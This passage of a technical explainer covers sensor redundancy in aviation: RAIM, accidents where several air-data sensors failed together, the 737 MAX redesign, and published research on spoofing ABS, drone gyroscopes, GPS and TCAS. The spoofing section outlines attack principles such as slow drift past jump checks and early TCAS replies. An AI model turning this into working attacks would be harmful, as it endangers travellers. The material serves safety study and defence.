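RAIM's guarantee is probabilistic. The receiver calculates a protection level, a radius around the estimated position that should contain the true position even if a satellite has an error too small for the test to catch. If this radius exceeds the alert limit for the current phase of flight, the receiver warns the crew not to rely on the position. For a non-precision approach, in which the crew has no electronic vertical guidance, the horizontal limit is 0.3 nautical miles (556 m). The protection level thus corresponds to the width of Marzullo's interval, and the alert limit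 is the largest acceptable width.

Basic RAIM assumes that at most one satellite is faulty at a time. Advanced RAIM, designed for receivers that use several constellations such as GPS and Galileo, replaces this assumption with fault probabilities. It considers many combinations of faults, including the failure of a whole constellation, and sets the protection level so that the total risk stays within a set limit. Someone must still supply the fault probabilities, and a spoofer who imitated all the satellites consistently could leave no mismatch to detect.

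### Choosing the number of faults to allow for

Each of these guarantees requires a limit on how many sensors can be wrong at once. In Rushby's machine-checked proof, this limit is an axiom, which the proof checker accepts without proof. A second axiom is that every working sensor's interval contains the true value.

If no value lies in n − f intervals, more than f sensors must be wrong, so f is too small. But the readings can't show that f is large enough, as the example of the vanes that agreed on [24, 26] shows. Intermittent faults make the limit harder to meet. Marzullo notes that if sensors fail briefly and recover, the total number that fail during one round of readings must not exceed f. Two sensors that each fail for a tenth of a second, one after the other, can therefore count as two faults.

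Engineers can choose f by calculating how often more than f sensors would be wrong. Suppose an aircraft has five vanes, and each is wrong on one flight in 1,000. If they fail independently, two or more are wrong on about one flight in 100,000, and three or more on about one in 100 million, so raising f from 1 to 2 reduces the risk a thousandfold. If instead 1 percent of each vane's faults have a cause that affects all five, all five are wrong on one flight in 100,000, and raising f to 2 only halves the risk.

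The share of common-cause failures therefore matters more than the failure rate of a single vane, and is harder to measure. To show with 95 percent confidence that such failures occur on fewer than one flight in a million, a fleet would need about three million flights without one. Logs of disagreements between vanes would not be enough, because vanes with the same error give matching readings. Investigators need a reference that works differently, such as an angle of attack calculated from the aircraft's pitch and its path through the air, or a workshop calibration of every vane after it comes off the aircraft. They could then count how often several vanes were wrong on the same flight, including flights on which nobody noticed a problem.

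## Accidents in which several sensors were wrong together

On each of the four flights below, a single cause made two or more of the airliner's sensors wrong at once. On three flights, the false readings agreed well enough for the computers to keep using them. On the fourth, Air France 447, the computers detected that the readings disagreed and handed control to the pilots.

| Flight | Sensors | Wrong | Common cause | What the computers did with the readings | What the automation then commanded |
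|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XL Airways 888T, 2008 | 3 angle-of-attack vanes | 2 | Rinse water froze inside them | Relied on the frozen pair | Full nose-up trim, no stall protection |
| Air France 447, 2009 | 3 pitot tubes | At least 2 | Ice crystals | Rejected the airspeeds | Nothing: the autopilot disconnected |
| Lufthansa 1829, 2014 | 3 angle-of-attack vanes | 2 | Freezing during the climb | Relied on the frozen pair, then rejected the correct vane | Nose down |
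| Gazpromavia 9608, 2024 | 4 angle-of-attack sensors | 2 | Swapped mounting plates | Combined them into a falsely high value | Nose down |

### XL Airways 888T

In November 2008 XL Airways Germany was about to return a leased Airbus A320 to Air New Zealand. Three days before the handover flight, workers at Perpignan in France rinsed dust off the fuselage. The maintenance manual told them to tape over the gaps around the angle-of-attack sensors first. They probably did not do this properly, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the French investigation, and water entered at least two of the three sensors. Electric current heats the vanes but not the insides of the sensor bodies, so the water froze at about 32,000 feet and two of the vanes stuck at about 4 degrees, their normal angle in cruise.

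The monitoring system gave no warning, because the two vanes had stuck at almost the same time and angle. The median of the three readings would have been correct on Qantas 72, but here it soon became one of the frozen values.

The lease called for in-flight checks, including one in which the pilots slow the aircraft until the stall protection activates. Under Airbus's manual, crews do this check at 14,000 feet and plan for the protection not working. This crew had no training for such flights, and air traffic control had already refused one of their maneuvers. They improvised the check at about 3,000 feet.

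The cockpit display showed the speed at which the protection should begin. The computers derived this speed from the measured angle of attack, so once the vanes had stuck, it fell in proportion to the airspeed, according to the official findings that Albright (2016) reproduces. The aircraft could therefore never slow down enough to reach the displayed limit. For example, if the limit was 70 percent of the current speed, the display would show 95 knots at an airspeed of 136 knots and 69 knots at an airspeed of 99 knots.

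As the captain waited for the protection, the automatic trim moved the stabilizer to its nose-up stop. At 99 knots the third vane, which still worked, set off the stall warning. The captain applied full thrust and pushed the nose down. The aircraft then rolled and pitched so violently that its airspeed readings diverged, and the computers treated all three air data units as failed. They switched to direct law, a mode without protections or automatic trim. The crew received a message to trim by hand, but nobody did. With the stabilizer still fully nose-up, the thrust raised the nose to 57 degrees and the speed fell below 40 knots. The aircraft crashed into the sea about a minute after the first stall warning, killing all seven people on board.

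The investigators named both the improvised check and the blocked sensors in their statement of the cause. If the crew had done the check at 14,000 feet, they would have had about 11,000 feet more to recover.

### Lufthansa 1829

Six years later, frozen vanes had the opposite effect on an Airbus A321 climbing out of Bilbao with 109 people on board. According to Airbus's analysis, given in the *Interim Report* (2015) of the BFU, Germany's accident investigator, two of the three vanes froze eight minutes after takeoff, at 19,500 feet and −35 °C. The computers kept using an angle of attack of about 4.5 degrees.

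That was a normal angle at the time. But the stall protection begins at a lower angle as the Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) rises. By Mach 0.675 this threshold had fallen to 4.2 degrees, below the frozen value. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the protection lowered the nose from 4.5 degrees above the horizon to 3.5 below. The co-pilot pulled his sidestick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The captain took over, pulled the stick fully back and leveled off at about 27,000 feet.

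On flight 888T, the frozen value was too low for slow flight, so the protection did not act when the crew needed it, whereas on this flight the value was too high for fast flight and the protection acted unnecessarily.

The A321's computers normally use only the first two vanes, but they compare each vane with the mean of all three and reject one that differs from it by more than a set limit. Suppose the two frozen vanes read 4.5 degrees and the correct one reads 1.5. The mean is 3.5, so the correct vane is off by 2 degrees and each frozen vane by only 1, and the correct vane reaches the limit first. On this flight, the computers rejected the correct vane about a minute after the nose went down.

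The fault message then listed vane 3 as faulty, although it was the one working correctly. The crew texted the airline's engineers, who first suggested switching off air data unit 3 if necessary. The crew tried this, but it changed nothing, so they switched the unit back on. The engineers then saw from the transmitted angles that vanes 1 and 2 might be frozen, and suggested that switching off unit 2 might be enough. When the crew did so, the computers had only one source left, because they had already rejected unit 3. The computers changed to alternate law, a mode with fewer protections, and stopped pushing the nose down. The crew had needed to hold the stick back for almost an hour. The aircraft landed safely.

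An examination of the three sensors found no contamination or damage that would explain the blockage. In December 2014 Airbus warned that if two or three vanes stuck at the same angle, even pulling the stick fully back might not stop the nose from dropping. Airbus told crews to switch off two of the three air data units, and EASA made the procedure mandatory the next day.

### Gazpromavia 9608

On 12 July 2024 a Superjet, a Russian regional airliner, crashed about six minutes after leaving a maintenance plant at Lukhovitsy, near Moscow, killing all three crew members. The Interstate Aviation Committee investigated the accident and published its final report in July 2025. The committee blamed mechanics for mixing up the covers of the left and right angle-of-attack sensors, according to its statement of causes as translated in BAAA's *Crash of a Sukhoi Superjet 100-95LR near Apraksino*.

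These covers, or overlay plates, set the angle at which each sensor sits on the fuselage. The manufacturer's instructions, quoted in AeroInside's *Gazpromavia SU95 near Moscow on Jul 12th 2024* (2025), require each plate to go back where it came from. Putting the left plate on the right side leaves only the right plate for the left side, so one mistake made the sensors on both sides wrong.

Early press reports put the error at about five degrees, which seems roughly right given the flight data. According to FlightGlobal, the two main air data systems showed angles of attack of 3.8 and 4.8 degrees during the takeoff roll, when the angle should be close to zero. In level flight, the angle of attack roughly equals the angle of the nose above the horizon, which was 5 to 6 degrees at 5,000 feet, but the two systems showed between 10 and 13.5. Altair's *Przyczyny katastrofy SSJ100 w 2024* (2025)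 gives a figure of 17 degrees for a different scenario, in which the investigators simulated a plate mounted inside out.

The Superjet's protection works from a consolidated angle of attack, a single value computed from the separate systems. Both main systems read too high, so the consolidated value was too high as well. The protection's threshold depends on the speed and the flap setting, and the readings crossed it as the crew retracted the flaps. The stabilizer then moved nose-down for 16 seconds. The autopilot was supposed to be climbing, but the aircraft began to descend.

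The first officer pulled his sidestick fully back, which disconnected the autopilot, and the captain took over. He stopped the descent at 4,500 feet and began a slight climb. But the aircraft was accelerating, and when it passed its maximum speed of 308 knots, a second protection extended the spoilers to slow it. This reduced the lift and tended to raise the nose, so the angle-of-attack protection pushed the nose down harder. For the last 28 seconds the captain held his stick fully back while the elevators stayed 6 degrees down. According to the Interstate Aviation Committee's *RRJ-95LR-100 RA-89049 12.07.2024* (2024), the aircraft hit the ground at 365 knots, descending at 17,000 feet per minute.

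The investigators attribute the crash to the two protections acting together. They also note that the crew let the speed exceed the limit, but link this to the crew's confusion when the aircraft did not respond as expected and to the lack of a procedure for the fault. The cockpit alerts did not make the fault clear. Warnings that the air data systems and airspeeds disagreed came and went about 20 times. The pilots compared their airspeeds, found them similar and carried on. Investigators believe that the crew suspected an airspeed fault, according to FlightGlobal's *Wrongly-maintained Superjet’s behaviour misled crew before overspeed and fatal dive*.

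Two months earlier, another Gazpromavia Superjet had shown false angles of attack on its first flight after maintenance. AeroInside appears to describe the same flight, reporting that one system's reading jumped to 7.2 degrees while the other two stayed near zero. That crew switched to the backup system and landed safely.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked its three pitot tubes. This made the airspeed readings wrong for about a minute at most.

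The flight control computers rejected any airspeed that differed too much from the other two, and if the remaining two then disagreed, they rejected those as well. They also monitored the value they had selected and reacted if it fell by more than 30 knots in a second, since a real airspeed can hardly drop that fast. This second check can work even when all three tubes fail together and their readings agree. The aircraft's automatic messages, as listed by the BEA, include "NAV ADR DISAGREE", which means the computers had rejected one air data unit and then found the other two inconsistent.

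The autopilot disconnected, and a second later the flight controls changed to alternate law, without protection against a high angle of attack. The pilots had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude, with unreliable airspeeds. The automation did not command a dive or climb in response to the false airspeeds. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilot flying had voiced concern several times about the turbulence and warm air ahead.

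He pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The airspeed readings had recovered long before then. The investigators listed difficulty in understanding the change to alternate law among the possible reasons for the crew's actions.

During the stall, the computers also rejected correct readings. They treated the angle of attack as invalid below 60 knots, because the vane that measures it needs enough airflow to line up properly. The measured airspeed fell below that limit, so the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the speed rose and the warning came back.

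### Outvoting a correct sensor or rejecting them all

The A320 and A321 kept full use of their flight controls after two of their three vanes froze, but the computers based the stall protection on false data. Voting among three vanes can tolerate only one fault, and the computers could not detect that two had failed because the frozen vanes agreed with each other. The A330's computers detected that they no longer had a reliable airspeed, but the pilots then lost the autopilot and some of the protections at once.

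Designers could have the aircraft turn off the stall protection whenever any of the three vanes disagrees with the others. On flight 888T, the third vane would have moved away from the frozen pair as the aircraft slowed, and a change to alternate law before the stall might have led the crew to abandon the check. On Lufthansa 1829, this rule would not have prevented the initial dive if it used the existing threshold, because the third vane crossed that threshold only a minute later. But the pilots could have stopped holding the stick back about 54 minutes sooner.

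The disadvantage is that a single faulty vane would also remove the protection. Suppose 100 flights have vane faults, with one wrong vane on 99 of them and two vanes wrong in the same way on the other. Voting keeps a correct protection on the 99 flights and a false one on the other. The stricter rule removes the protection on all 100, which is better only if a false protection is dangerous enough to justify losing a correct one on 99 flights.

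Handing over to the crew often ends safely. The BEA's *Serious incident to an Airbus A320 operated by British Airways* uses preliminary British data to describe a case from July 2026. One air data unit failed on the approach to Heathrow and triggered a stall warning, and the crew continued in alternate law. The pilots may have reacted aggressively to a second warning at 3,000 feet, but they landed safely. Even with only one failed unit, they had to judge stall warnings close to the ground.

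### Which remedies would have worked

| Remedy | XL Airways 888T | Lufthansa 1829 | Air France 447 | Gazpromavia 9608 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different types of sensor | Probably | Probably | Only without pitot tubes | Only with a different mounting |
| Estimate from other measurements | Yes | Probably not at first, but later | Yes | Yes |
| Check for readings that never change | Yes | Yes | No | No |
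| Better maintenance checks | Yes | No known error to catch | No | Yes |
| Limits on automatic commands | Only for the trim | Yes | No | Probably |

Using different types of sensor helps only if the same cause would not make them all fail. A sensor with no bearings to freeze might have kept working on the two Airbus flights with stuck vanes. But a second brand of pitot tube could fill with the same ice crystals, and a different sensor mounted on the Superjet's swapped plates would still have pointed the wrong way. Changing a part that all the sensors share can also help. After an earlier case of blocked vanes, the US Department of Transportation published a directive that let A320 operators replace the conical plates around their sensors with flat ones instead of relying on an emergency procedure.

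Estimating the angle of attack from other measurements is more broadly useful. With the wings level, it is roughly the angle of the nose above the horizon minus the angle of the flight path. Boeing later added a computed angle of this general kind to the 737 MAX. The estimates below use the recorded flight data and assume an airspeed of 400 knots for the Lufthansa flight.

| Moment | Nose angle | Flight path | Estimated angle of attack | Value the computers used |
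|---|---|---|---|---|
| XL Airways 888T, first stall warning | 18.6° | About −1° | About 20° | About 4° |
| Lufthansa 1829, before the dive | 4.5° | About 0.7° | 3.8° | 4.5° |
| Lufthansa 1829, during the dive | −3.5° | About −5.7° | 2.2° | 4.5° |
| Gazpromavia 9608, level at 5,000 feet | 5–6° | 0° | 5–6° | 10–13.5° |

The estimate clearly shows the error on the XL Airways and Gazpromavia flights. On the Lufthansa flight, it differs from the frozen value by only 0.7 degrees before the dive, too little to prove a fault. But a minute later it would have been evidence for the third vane's reading over those of the other two.

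The A320 already had a cross-check of this type. One computer calculated the aircraft's weight from its angle of attack, and another calculated it from the takeoff weight and the fuel used. On flight 888T the two results differed, and a message to check the weight appeared. The crew did not notice the message, which did not mention the vanes. A similar calculation could have helped on Air France 447. In steady flight, the weight and the angle of attack determine the airspeed, and the angle-of-attack vanes were working when the pitot tubes froze. The method fails if ice blocks both kinds of sensor.

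The computers could also have checked for readings that had stopped changing. Both Lufthansa vanes had been stuck for more than six minutes when the nose dropped, and the vanes on flight 888T had been stuck for about 40 minutes when the aircraft stalled. A working vane moves at least slightly whenever the aircraft turns or changes speed. However, it may hardly move in smooth cruise, so engineers would have to choose carefully how long a reading could stay the same before it counted as a fault. The check would have missed the Superjet's error, because its sensors moved normally but their readings were offset. The BFU collected airlines' analyses of how often vanes had stuck so it could estimate the probability of another incident like Lufthansa's.

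Maintenance checks work best for lasting errors such as that offset. After the crash, the Superjet's manufacturer told airlines to double-check installations and not to let one mechanic replace more than one angle-of-attack sensor per aircraft, which makes it less likely that one person's misunderstanding will affect several sensors. Plates shaped to fit only one side would have prevented the swap, and an automatic comparison with zero on the runway would have caught the error before takeoff. On flight 888T, moving the vanes by hand before departure would probably have found nothing, because the water had not yet frozen. The crucial precaution was taping the sensors before the rinse.

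Limiting automatic commands does not require knowing which sensor is wrong. On the Superjet, a rule that let the pilot override the protection by holding the stick fully back for a few seconds would probably have saved the aircraft, because it had thousands of feet in which to recover. On flight 888T, the trim would have had to stop well short of full nose-up. On Air France 447, a limit would have changed nothing, because the automation had stopped giving commands.

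These limits also weaken the protection in a real stall, when a frightened pilot may hold the stick fully back, as the pilot of Air France 447 did for much of the descent. One compromise would give the protection full authority only while all the vanes agree with an estimate from other measurements, and much less authority otherwise. Under this rule, the Superjet's protection would have had only limited authority by the time the flaps came up.

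## How the 737 MAX was changed between 2019 and 2026

Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019 after the Ethiopian crash. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020 with new flight control software, and EASA followed in January 2021. The new software stops a single false vane reading from triggering MCAS. A false reading could still set off the stall warning and corrupt the airspeed display, and the FAA did not certify an aircraft with Boeing's remedy for that until October 2026.

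### The redesign of November 2020

The FAA (2020) described the changes in a summary of its review. Several also affect speed trim, the wider function that includes MCAS and moves the stabilizer as speed changes in manual flight.

| Change | How it works | Earlier assumption it removes or weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of the vanes | If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS and speed trim shut off for the rest of the flight | Pilots will cope if the one vane in use is wrong |
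| One activation per event | MCAS cannot act again until the measured angle has fallen well below the threshold | Pilots fully retrim after every command |
| Command limit | MCAS stops while the control column alone can still maneuver the aircraft | Pilots use the trim or cutout switches in time |
| Cross-check between computers | Each flight control computer can block a wrong trim command from the other | Pilots react quickly to a computer fault |
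| AOA DISAGREE alert | It works on every aircraft | Crews can manage without the alert |
| Procedures and training | Eight new or revised procedures, with simulator training | Existing training is enough |
| Vane checks | Airlines test both vanes before the aircraft returns to service, and repair shops add an independent final check | A newly fitted vane is correctly calibrated |

MCAS now acts only if the angle of attack rises above the threshold after the flaps are up. On both accident flights the false reading was already high when the crew retracted the flaps, so this rule alone would probably have kept MCAS inactive. If MCAS acts, it moves the stabilizer by at most 2.5 degrees per event. Trimming by the crew pauses the command but no longer leads to a new one.

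The command limit covers the case where a sensor reading repeatedly crosses the threshold and the software counts each crossing as a separate event. The software shuts MCAS off if the stabilizer moves too far from where it was when MCAS first acted. The FAA does not expect this limit ever to be needed.

The FAA also required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. The safety argument therefore no longer centers on Boeing's four-second response time, though it still relies partly on pilots. EASA reviewed the remaining ways the stabilizer could run away and found Boeing's assumptions about crews reasonable, given the new procedures and training (*Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report*, 2021).

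The cross-check between computers guards against a failure inside one computer, which played no part in the accidents. Boeing and the FAA found that such a failure, though extremely remote, could move the stabilizer and require a timely response from the pilots. Each computer now calculates what the other's trim command should be, and blocks the command if the two differ for a total of one second. Both calculations use the same input data, so a false vane reading that got past the earlier checks would produce the same wrong command in both, and the cross-check would not catch it.

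The AOA DISAGREE alert previously worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge. It appears when the vanes differ by more than 10 degrees for 10 seconds. A difference of 7 degrees would therefore not trigger the alert, though it would shut off MCAS and light a "SPEED TRIM FAIL" warning.

### What comparing two vanes can do

Boeing chose the 5.5-degree limit to allow for the sensors' tolerances and for brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. On the Lion Air and Ethiopian flights, the vanes' readings differed by far more than that.

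Smaller errors pass the comparison and go to a second filter, called middle-value select. It takes the median of the left reading, the right reading and its own previous output, which starts at zero. Suppose the left vane reads 5 degrees too high:

| True angle | Left vane | Right vane | Previous output | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4° | 9° | 4° | 0° | 4° |
| 8° | 13° | 8° | 4° | 8° |
| 5° | 10° | 5° | 8° | 8° |

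While the angle rises, the filter's output follows the lower reading, so a vane that reads slightly too high cannot trigger MCAS by itself. When the angle falls, the output lags, which could make MCAS reset late. The FAA says the filter is meant to reduce the effect of small oscillations in a reading.

A disagreement doesn't show which vane is faulty, so the software shuts the function off. Satcom Guru's *737 AoA and Redundancy* (2019) calls this "fail-passive" and notes that a function needs a third source to break the tie if it has to keep working.

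The comparison also misses an error that affects both vanes alike. The false readings from the Gazpromavia Superjet's two main systems differed by only 1 degree during the takeoff roll, so both would have passed a check with a 5.5-degree limit.

MCAS still runs on a single angle-of-attack sensor if the electronics detect a broken circuit in the other one. The software then uses the remaining sensor's readings without comparing them to anything. The FAA accepts this because it considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because the resulting MCAS command could not exceed 2.5 degrees. A single cause could make both sensors fail, which would undermine the first reason, but the limit on the command would still hold.

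### Why losing MCAS was acceptable

With two vanes, a fault in either one can shut MCAS off. If each vane gave a false reading once in 100,000 flight hours (a hypothetical rate), the aircraft would lose MCAS about once in 50,000 hours, which is acceptable only if losing MCAS does little harm.

EASA's flight tests supported this, showing that the aircraft remained stable without MCAS and could continue to a safe landing. Boeing and the FAA also tested stalls with and without MCAS and speed trim, and found that the basic stall characteristics complied with the rules either way. The aircraft still needs MCAS to comply fully with the rules on column feel, but only in maneuvers outside normal operation. Losing MCAS would matter only if a pilot flew one of these maneuvers after a vane had failed.

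The stall warning and the airspeed display still depended on the vanes after 2020, and shutting off either would be a much greater loss. In simulator tests, EASA found that the original procedure for unreliable airspeed gave crews too much work. The revised procedure lets them stop the stick shaker by pulling a circuit breaker. EASA also banned the aircraft from certain approaches that require very precise navigation, because its tests of sensor failures had not fully shown that those approaches were safe.

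### Europe's request for a third source

EASA wanted more than this because more and more of the 737's systems had come to depend on angle-of-attack data. According to AviationPros' *Foreign Regulators Demand Substantial New Changes to Boeing 737 Max Flight Controls*, EASA regarded the Airbus A320's three vanes as a good design and wanted Boeing to match it, though not necessarily with a third vane. The alternative was a "synthetic" sensor, which calculates the angle of attack from other measurements, such as the angles of the nose and the flight path. Cyprus Mail's *Europe lifts safety ban on Boeing 737 MAX jet* (2021) compares this third source to a jury.

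The calculated angle of attack is only as independent of the vanes as its inputs are. Gyroscopes and accelerometers work without the vanes, but they measure motion relative to the ground, not the air. At 200 knots, a 10-knot updraft raises the true angle of attack by about 3 degrees without changing the inertial estimate. A calculation from airspeed and weight would respond to the updraft, but the 737 uses the vanes to correct its airspeed, so a faulty vane reading could corrupt the estimate meant to check it.

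The FAA opposed the proposal, Cyprus Mail reports, and disagreed with EASA over whether the existing changes were enough for pilots to handle any sensor failure. EASA did not make a third sensor a condition for the return to service. Patrick Ky, EASA's director, told Fortune (2020) that the aircraft was already safe enough and that a third sensor could make it safer. He expected development to take 20 to 24 months.

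Boeing studied a third physical vane and decided against it. FlightGlobal reports that EASA accepted the decision because the 737's separate, older systems would have made the installation a major engineering project. Boeing instead offered better monitoring of the two existing vanes and a way for pilots to choose the source of air data.

### The enhanced angle-of-attack system

*Boeing Jump-Starts 737 MAX Angle-Of-Attack System Retrofits* (Broderick, 2023) and *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (Boeing, 2026) both describe five software monitors in the retrofitted angle-of-attack system that check the two physical vanes. Broderick also calls the system a third source of angle-of-attack data, and US law calls it "synthetic". If the description of the monitors is right, the system is less like a separate calculation of the angle than the word "synthetic" suggests.

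Each monitor compares a vane with how it should behave in a particular situation. Boeing gives three examples:

- As the nose lifts at takeoff, the vane should swing briefly to a high value.
- Once the aircraft has gained enough speed, the reading should return to near zero.
- A vane that hits a bird may jump to a very high value and lose the electric current that keeps it free of ice.

If a vane fails a check, the software either blocks its data or substitutes a default value, so the error doesn't spread to other calculations. The pilots see "AOA FAIL" and which side failed. A new switch, which Canada's regulator had required, lets them silence the stick shaker if a false reading gets past the monitors.

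The expected behavior partly serves as a third sensor, much like Marzullo's "model sensor" for the train. Comparing each vane with it can identify the faulty one, and could in principle reject both if they were wrong in the same way. The loss of heater current is also evidence of damage, independent of the angle the vane reports. But if both vanes fail, the monitors cannot supply the true angle. EASA acknowledged that the aircraft might lose some speed-trim functions after even one failure.

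A vane reading 20 degrees too high, as on Lion Air 610, should fail the near-zero check, and the jump in the vane reading on Ethiopian Airlines 302 resembles the bird-strike example. Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records from the MAX and the previous 737 generation and concluded that the monitors would have caught every vane failure they found.

That is good evidence about known types of failure but weaker evidence about new ones, since the A330's algorithm also handled the faults its designers expected. The three published checks might not catch vanes that froze in cruise at a plausible angle, as on the XL Airways flight. An offset of 4 or 5 degrees, like the Superjet's, might also fall within the monitors' tolerance. Boeing has not published the tolerances or the rate of false alarms, so outsiders cannot judge whether the monitors would catch either fault.

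### Critics and the regulators' reply

The FAA received 229 comments on its proposed conditions for the return to service. According to AirInsight, one was a request from the British Airline Pilots Association for a third sensor. Some victims' relatives criticized Europe's decision to clear the aircraft.

EASA replied that none of the comments on its own draft justified major changes, according to Aviation Today (2021). It said it had started its review from scratch, including the assumptions about pilots' reaction times. It acknowledged that no formal requirement called for a third sensor. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), the report of an independent panel, found the new MCAS compliant and safe. The panel left four longer-term items open, including a better way to prioritize the alert for disagreeing airspeeds.

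EASA's own findings partly support the critics. When its pilots flew failure scenarios in a simulator, the results did not always match Boeing's documents. EASA also found that Boeing gave too little weight to human factors when analysing single and multiple failures, and that the problems with MCAS's development were not isolated. EASA judged that none of this made the aircraft unsafe, and obtained commitments from Boeing to improve its methods for later models.

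### Certification and the deadlines

In late 2022, two 737 MAX models, the small 737-7 and the large 737-10, still lacked FAA certification. The 2020 certification act would have required a modern crew-alerting system on any airliner the FAA had not certified by the end of December 2022. TRENDS MENA reports that Boeing's chief executive had said the company might cancel the 737-10 if it had to comply.

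Congress exempted both models in a spending bill passed that month, but required safety improvements across the whole MAX fleet. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) lists these as a synthetic enhanced angle-of-attack system and a means of shutting off stall and overspeed warnings, or equivalents. The law sets two deadlines, both counted from the certification of the 737-10:

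- After one year, the FAA may not issue a first airworthiness certificate (the approval of an individual aircraft) to any 737 MAX whose design lacks the improvements.
- After three years, nobody may operate a 737 MAX without them.

The FAA certified the 737-10 on 20 October 2026. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) gives the resulting deadlines as October 2027 for new aircraft and October 2029 for those already flying, which matches the periods in the FAA's notice. Aircraft that returned to service in late 2020 may therefore fly for almost nine years with only the first redesign.

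Besides software changes, the retrofit requires mechanics to add wiring in the cockpit and the electronics bay and fit a new cockpit panel. Boeing began wiring new aircraft for the system in the summer of 2022. The FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* advises US airlines to install the changes at the earliest suitable maintenance visit, and notes that the law requires Boeing, as the type certificate holder, to pay for them.

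The FAA (2026) certified the 737-7 first, on 3 August, after requiring a redesigned engine anti-ice system and updates to the flight control software and crew alerts. Boeing was then preparing for the first deliveries. The fleet deadlines also cover the 737-7, so Boeing can legally deliver it without the enhanced angle-of-attack system until October 2027, but any aircraft delivered without the system will need the retrofit by October 2029.

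## Sensor spoofing and the limits of a verified controller

Boeing's new monitors for the 737 MAX check for known types of vane failure. An attacker can study such checks and choose a false signal that passes them. For example, a program that rejects any distance reading that jumps by 15 m catches many broken sensors, but an attacker who increases the error by 1 m every second can make the reading wrong by 15 m after 15 seconds without causing a jump.

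An attacker is limited by physics and access, such as how close the transmitter must be and how fast it must respond, rather than by the sensor's failure rate. The attacker can choose the moment when an error does the most harm and may deceive every aircraft in range at once. Researchers have measured some of these limits.

### Magnetic fields and sound

An anti-lock braking system (ABS) eases the brake on a wheel that is about to lock, because a sliding tire grips the road less. It measures each wheel's speed with a magnetic sensor beside a toothed ring that turns with the wheel. Each passing tooth changes the magnetic field, so the frequency of the changes gives the speed.

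In *Noninvasive Spoofing Attacks For Anti-lock Braking Systems* (2013), Shoukry, Martin and colleagues placed a thin coil between a wheel-speed sensor and the ring whose magnetic field it reads. Adding a second field made the reading wrong, but they could not control it because the ring's own field still reached the sensor. A later version canceled the ring's field and substituted another. In a bench test with two Mazda sensors and a ring turned by a motor, the attacked sensor gave almost exactly the speed they had chosen, while the other recorded the true one.

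Shoukry and colleagues studied the attack's effect on a car only in a simulator. In the simulation, the driver brakes on ice, and at that moment the right rear wheel-speed sensor starts to read zero. The ABS treats a wheel at zero speed on a moving car as locked, so it applies no brake to that wheel. The other three wheels slow down and the car slides off the road. The attack requires someone to fit hardware under the car beforehand, and the researchers built it only for the simpler of the two common sensor types.

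Sound can disturb a gyroscope, the sensor a drone uses to measure its own rotation. Cheap gyroscopes contain a tiny vibrating mass that rotation pushes sideways, and sound at the right pitch can shake the same mass. In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015), Son, Shin and colleagues played tones to 15 types of gyroscope and found that seven responded. They then flew two drones carrying affected types, with a small loudspeaker mounted 10 cm from the gyroscope.

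One drone crashed in all 20 trials. Its flight software used the gyroscope's output without any check, and the rotor commands swung between their lowest and highest permitted values. The other drone kept flying normally. Sound disturbed its gyroscope only around the vertical axis, and an onboard magnetometer measured heading independently. Son and colleagues calculated that a far more powerful loudspeaker could work from about 37 meters away, but they did not test this. *Un-Rocking Drones* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2023), from the same laboratory, examines how a drone can recover from such an attack.

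*Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* uses the term "out-of-band" for attacks that alter a reading without changing the quantity being measured. The sound attack is out-of-band because the drone was not rotating as its gyroscope indicated. An engineer who tests a gyroscope by turning it at known speeds in a quiet room would not find this vulnerability. The evidence for a sensor assumption therefore has to cover influences the sensor was never meant to respond to.

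### False positions from satellites

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of very weak radio signals, whose civilian format is public. Spoofing replaces these signals with imitations, and the receiver keeps reporting a position that looks normal, whereas jamming drowns the signals out and the receiver usually detects that it has no position.

A University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys spoofed the GPS signals of a small helicopter drone in New Mexico in 2012. The false signals made the hovering drone appear to rise, so its autopilot descended until a safety pilot took over to keep it from hitting the ground. In 2013 the team shifted the apparent position of a yacht in the Mediterranean, with its owner's consent. The display showed a deviation that had not happened, and the crew steered off their true course to correct it.

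Airliners now regularly encounter interference, but counts vary widely. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization recorded 36,253 events from January 2023 to September 2024, about 1,700 a month. A separate working group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in a single month. Both figures may be right, because one event can affect many flights and crews do not report everything.

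More recent evidence shows concern but gives no comparable total. According to sUAS News' *Civil Aviation Authority issues guidance as counter-drone technology disrupts UK airspace* (2026), the UK regulator described a "dramatic increase" in jamming by British military and police, mostly to stop drones. Ryan's *FAA Explores New Interference Detection System* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the FAA was looking for technology to detect and locate radio interference across US airspace.

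### False aircraft on the collision-avoidance display

TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on today's airliners, sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and receives their replies. It issues a traffic advisory to warn pilots of a possible conflict and a resolution advisory to instruct them to climb or descend. Pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if air traffic control has told them otherwise.

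TCAS takes the other aircraft's altitude from its reply but measures the distance itself. With modern transponders, which wait 128 microseconds before replying, the distance is

R = (c / 2) × (ΔT − 128 μs)

where c is the speed of light and ΔT is the time between query and reply. A device on the ground that answers one microsecond early therefore appears 150 meters closer than it is. For years this protected TCAS, because researchers' equipment answered far too slowly.

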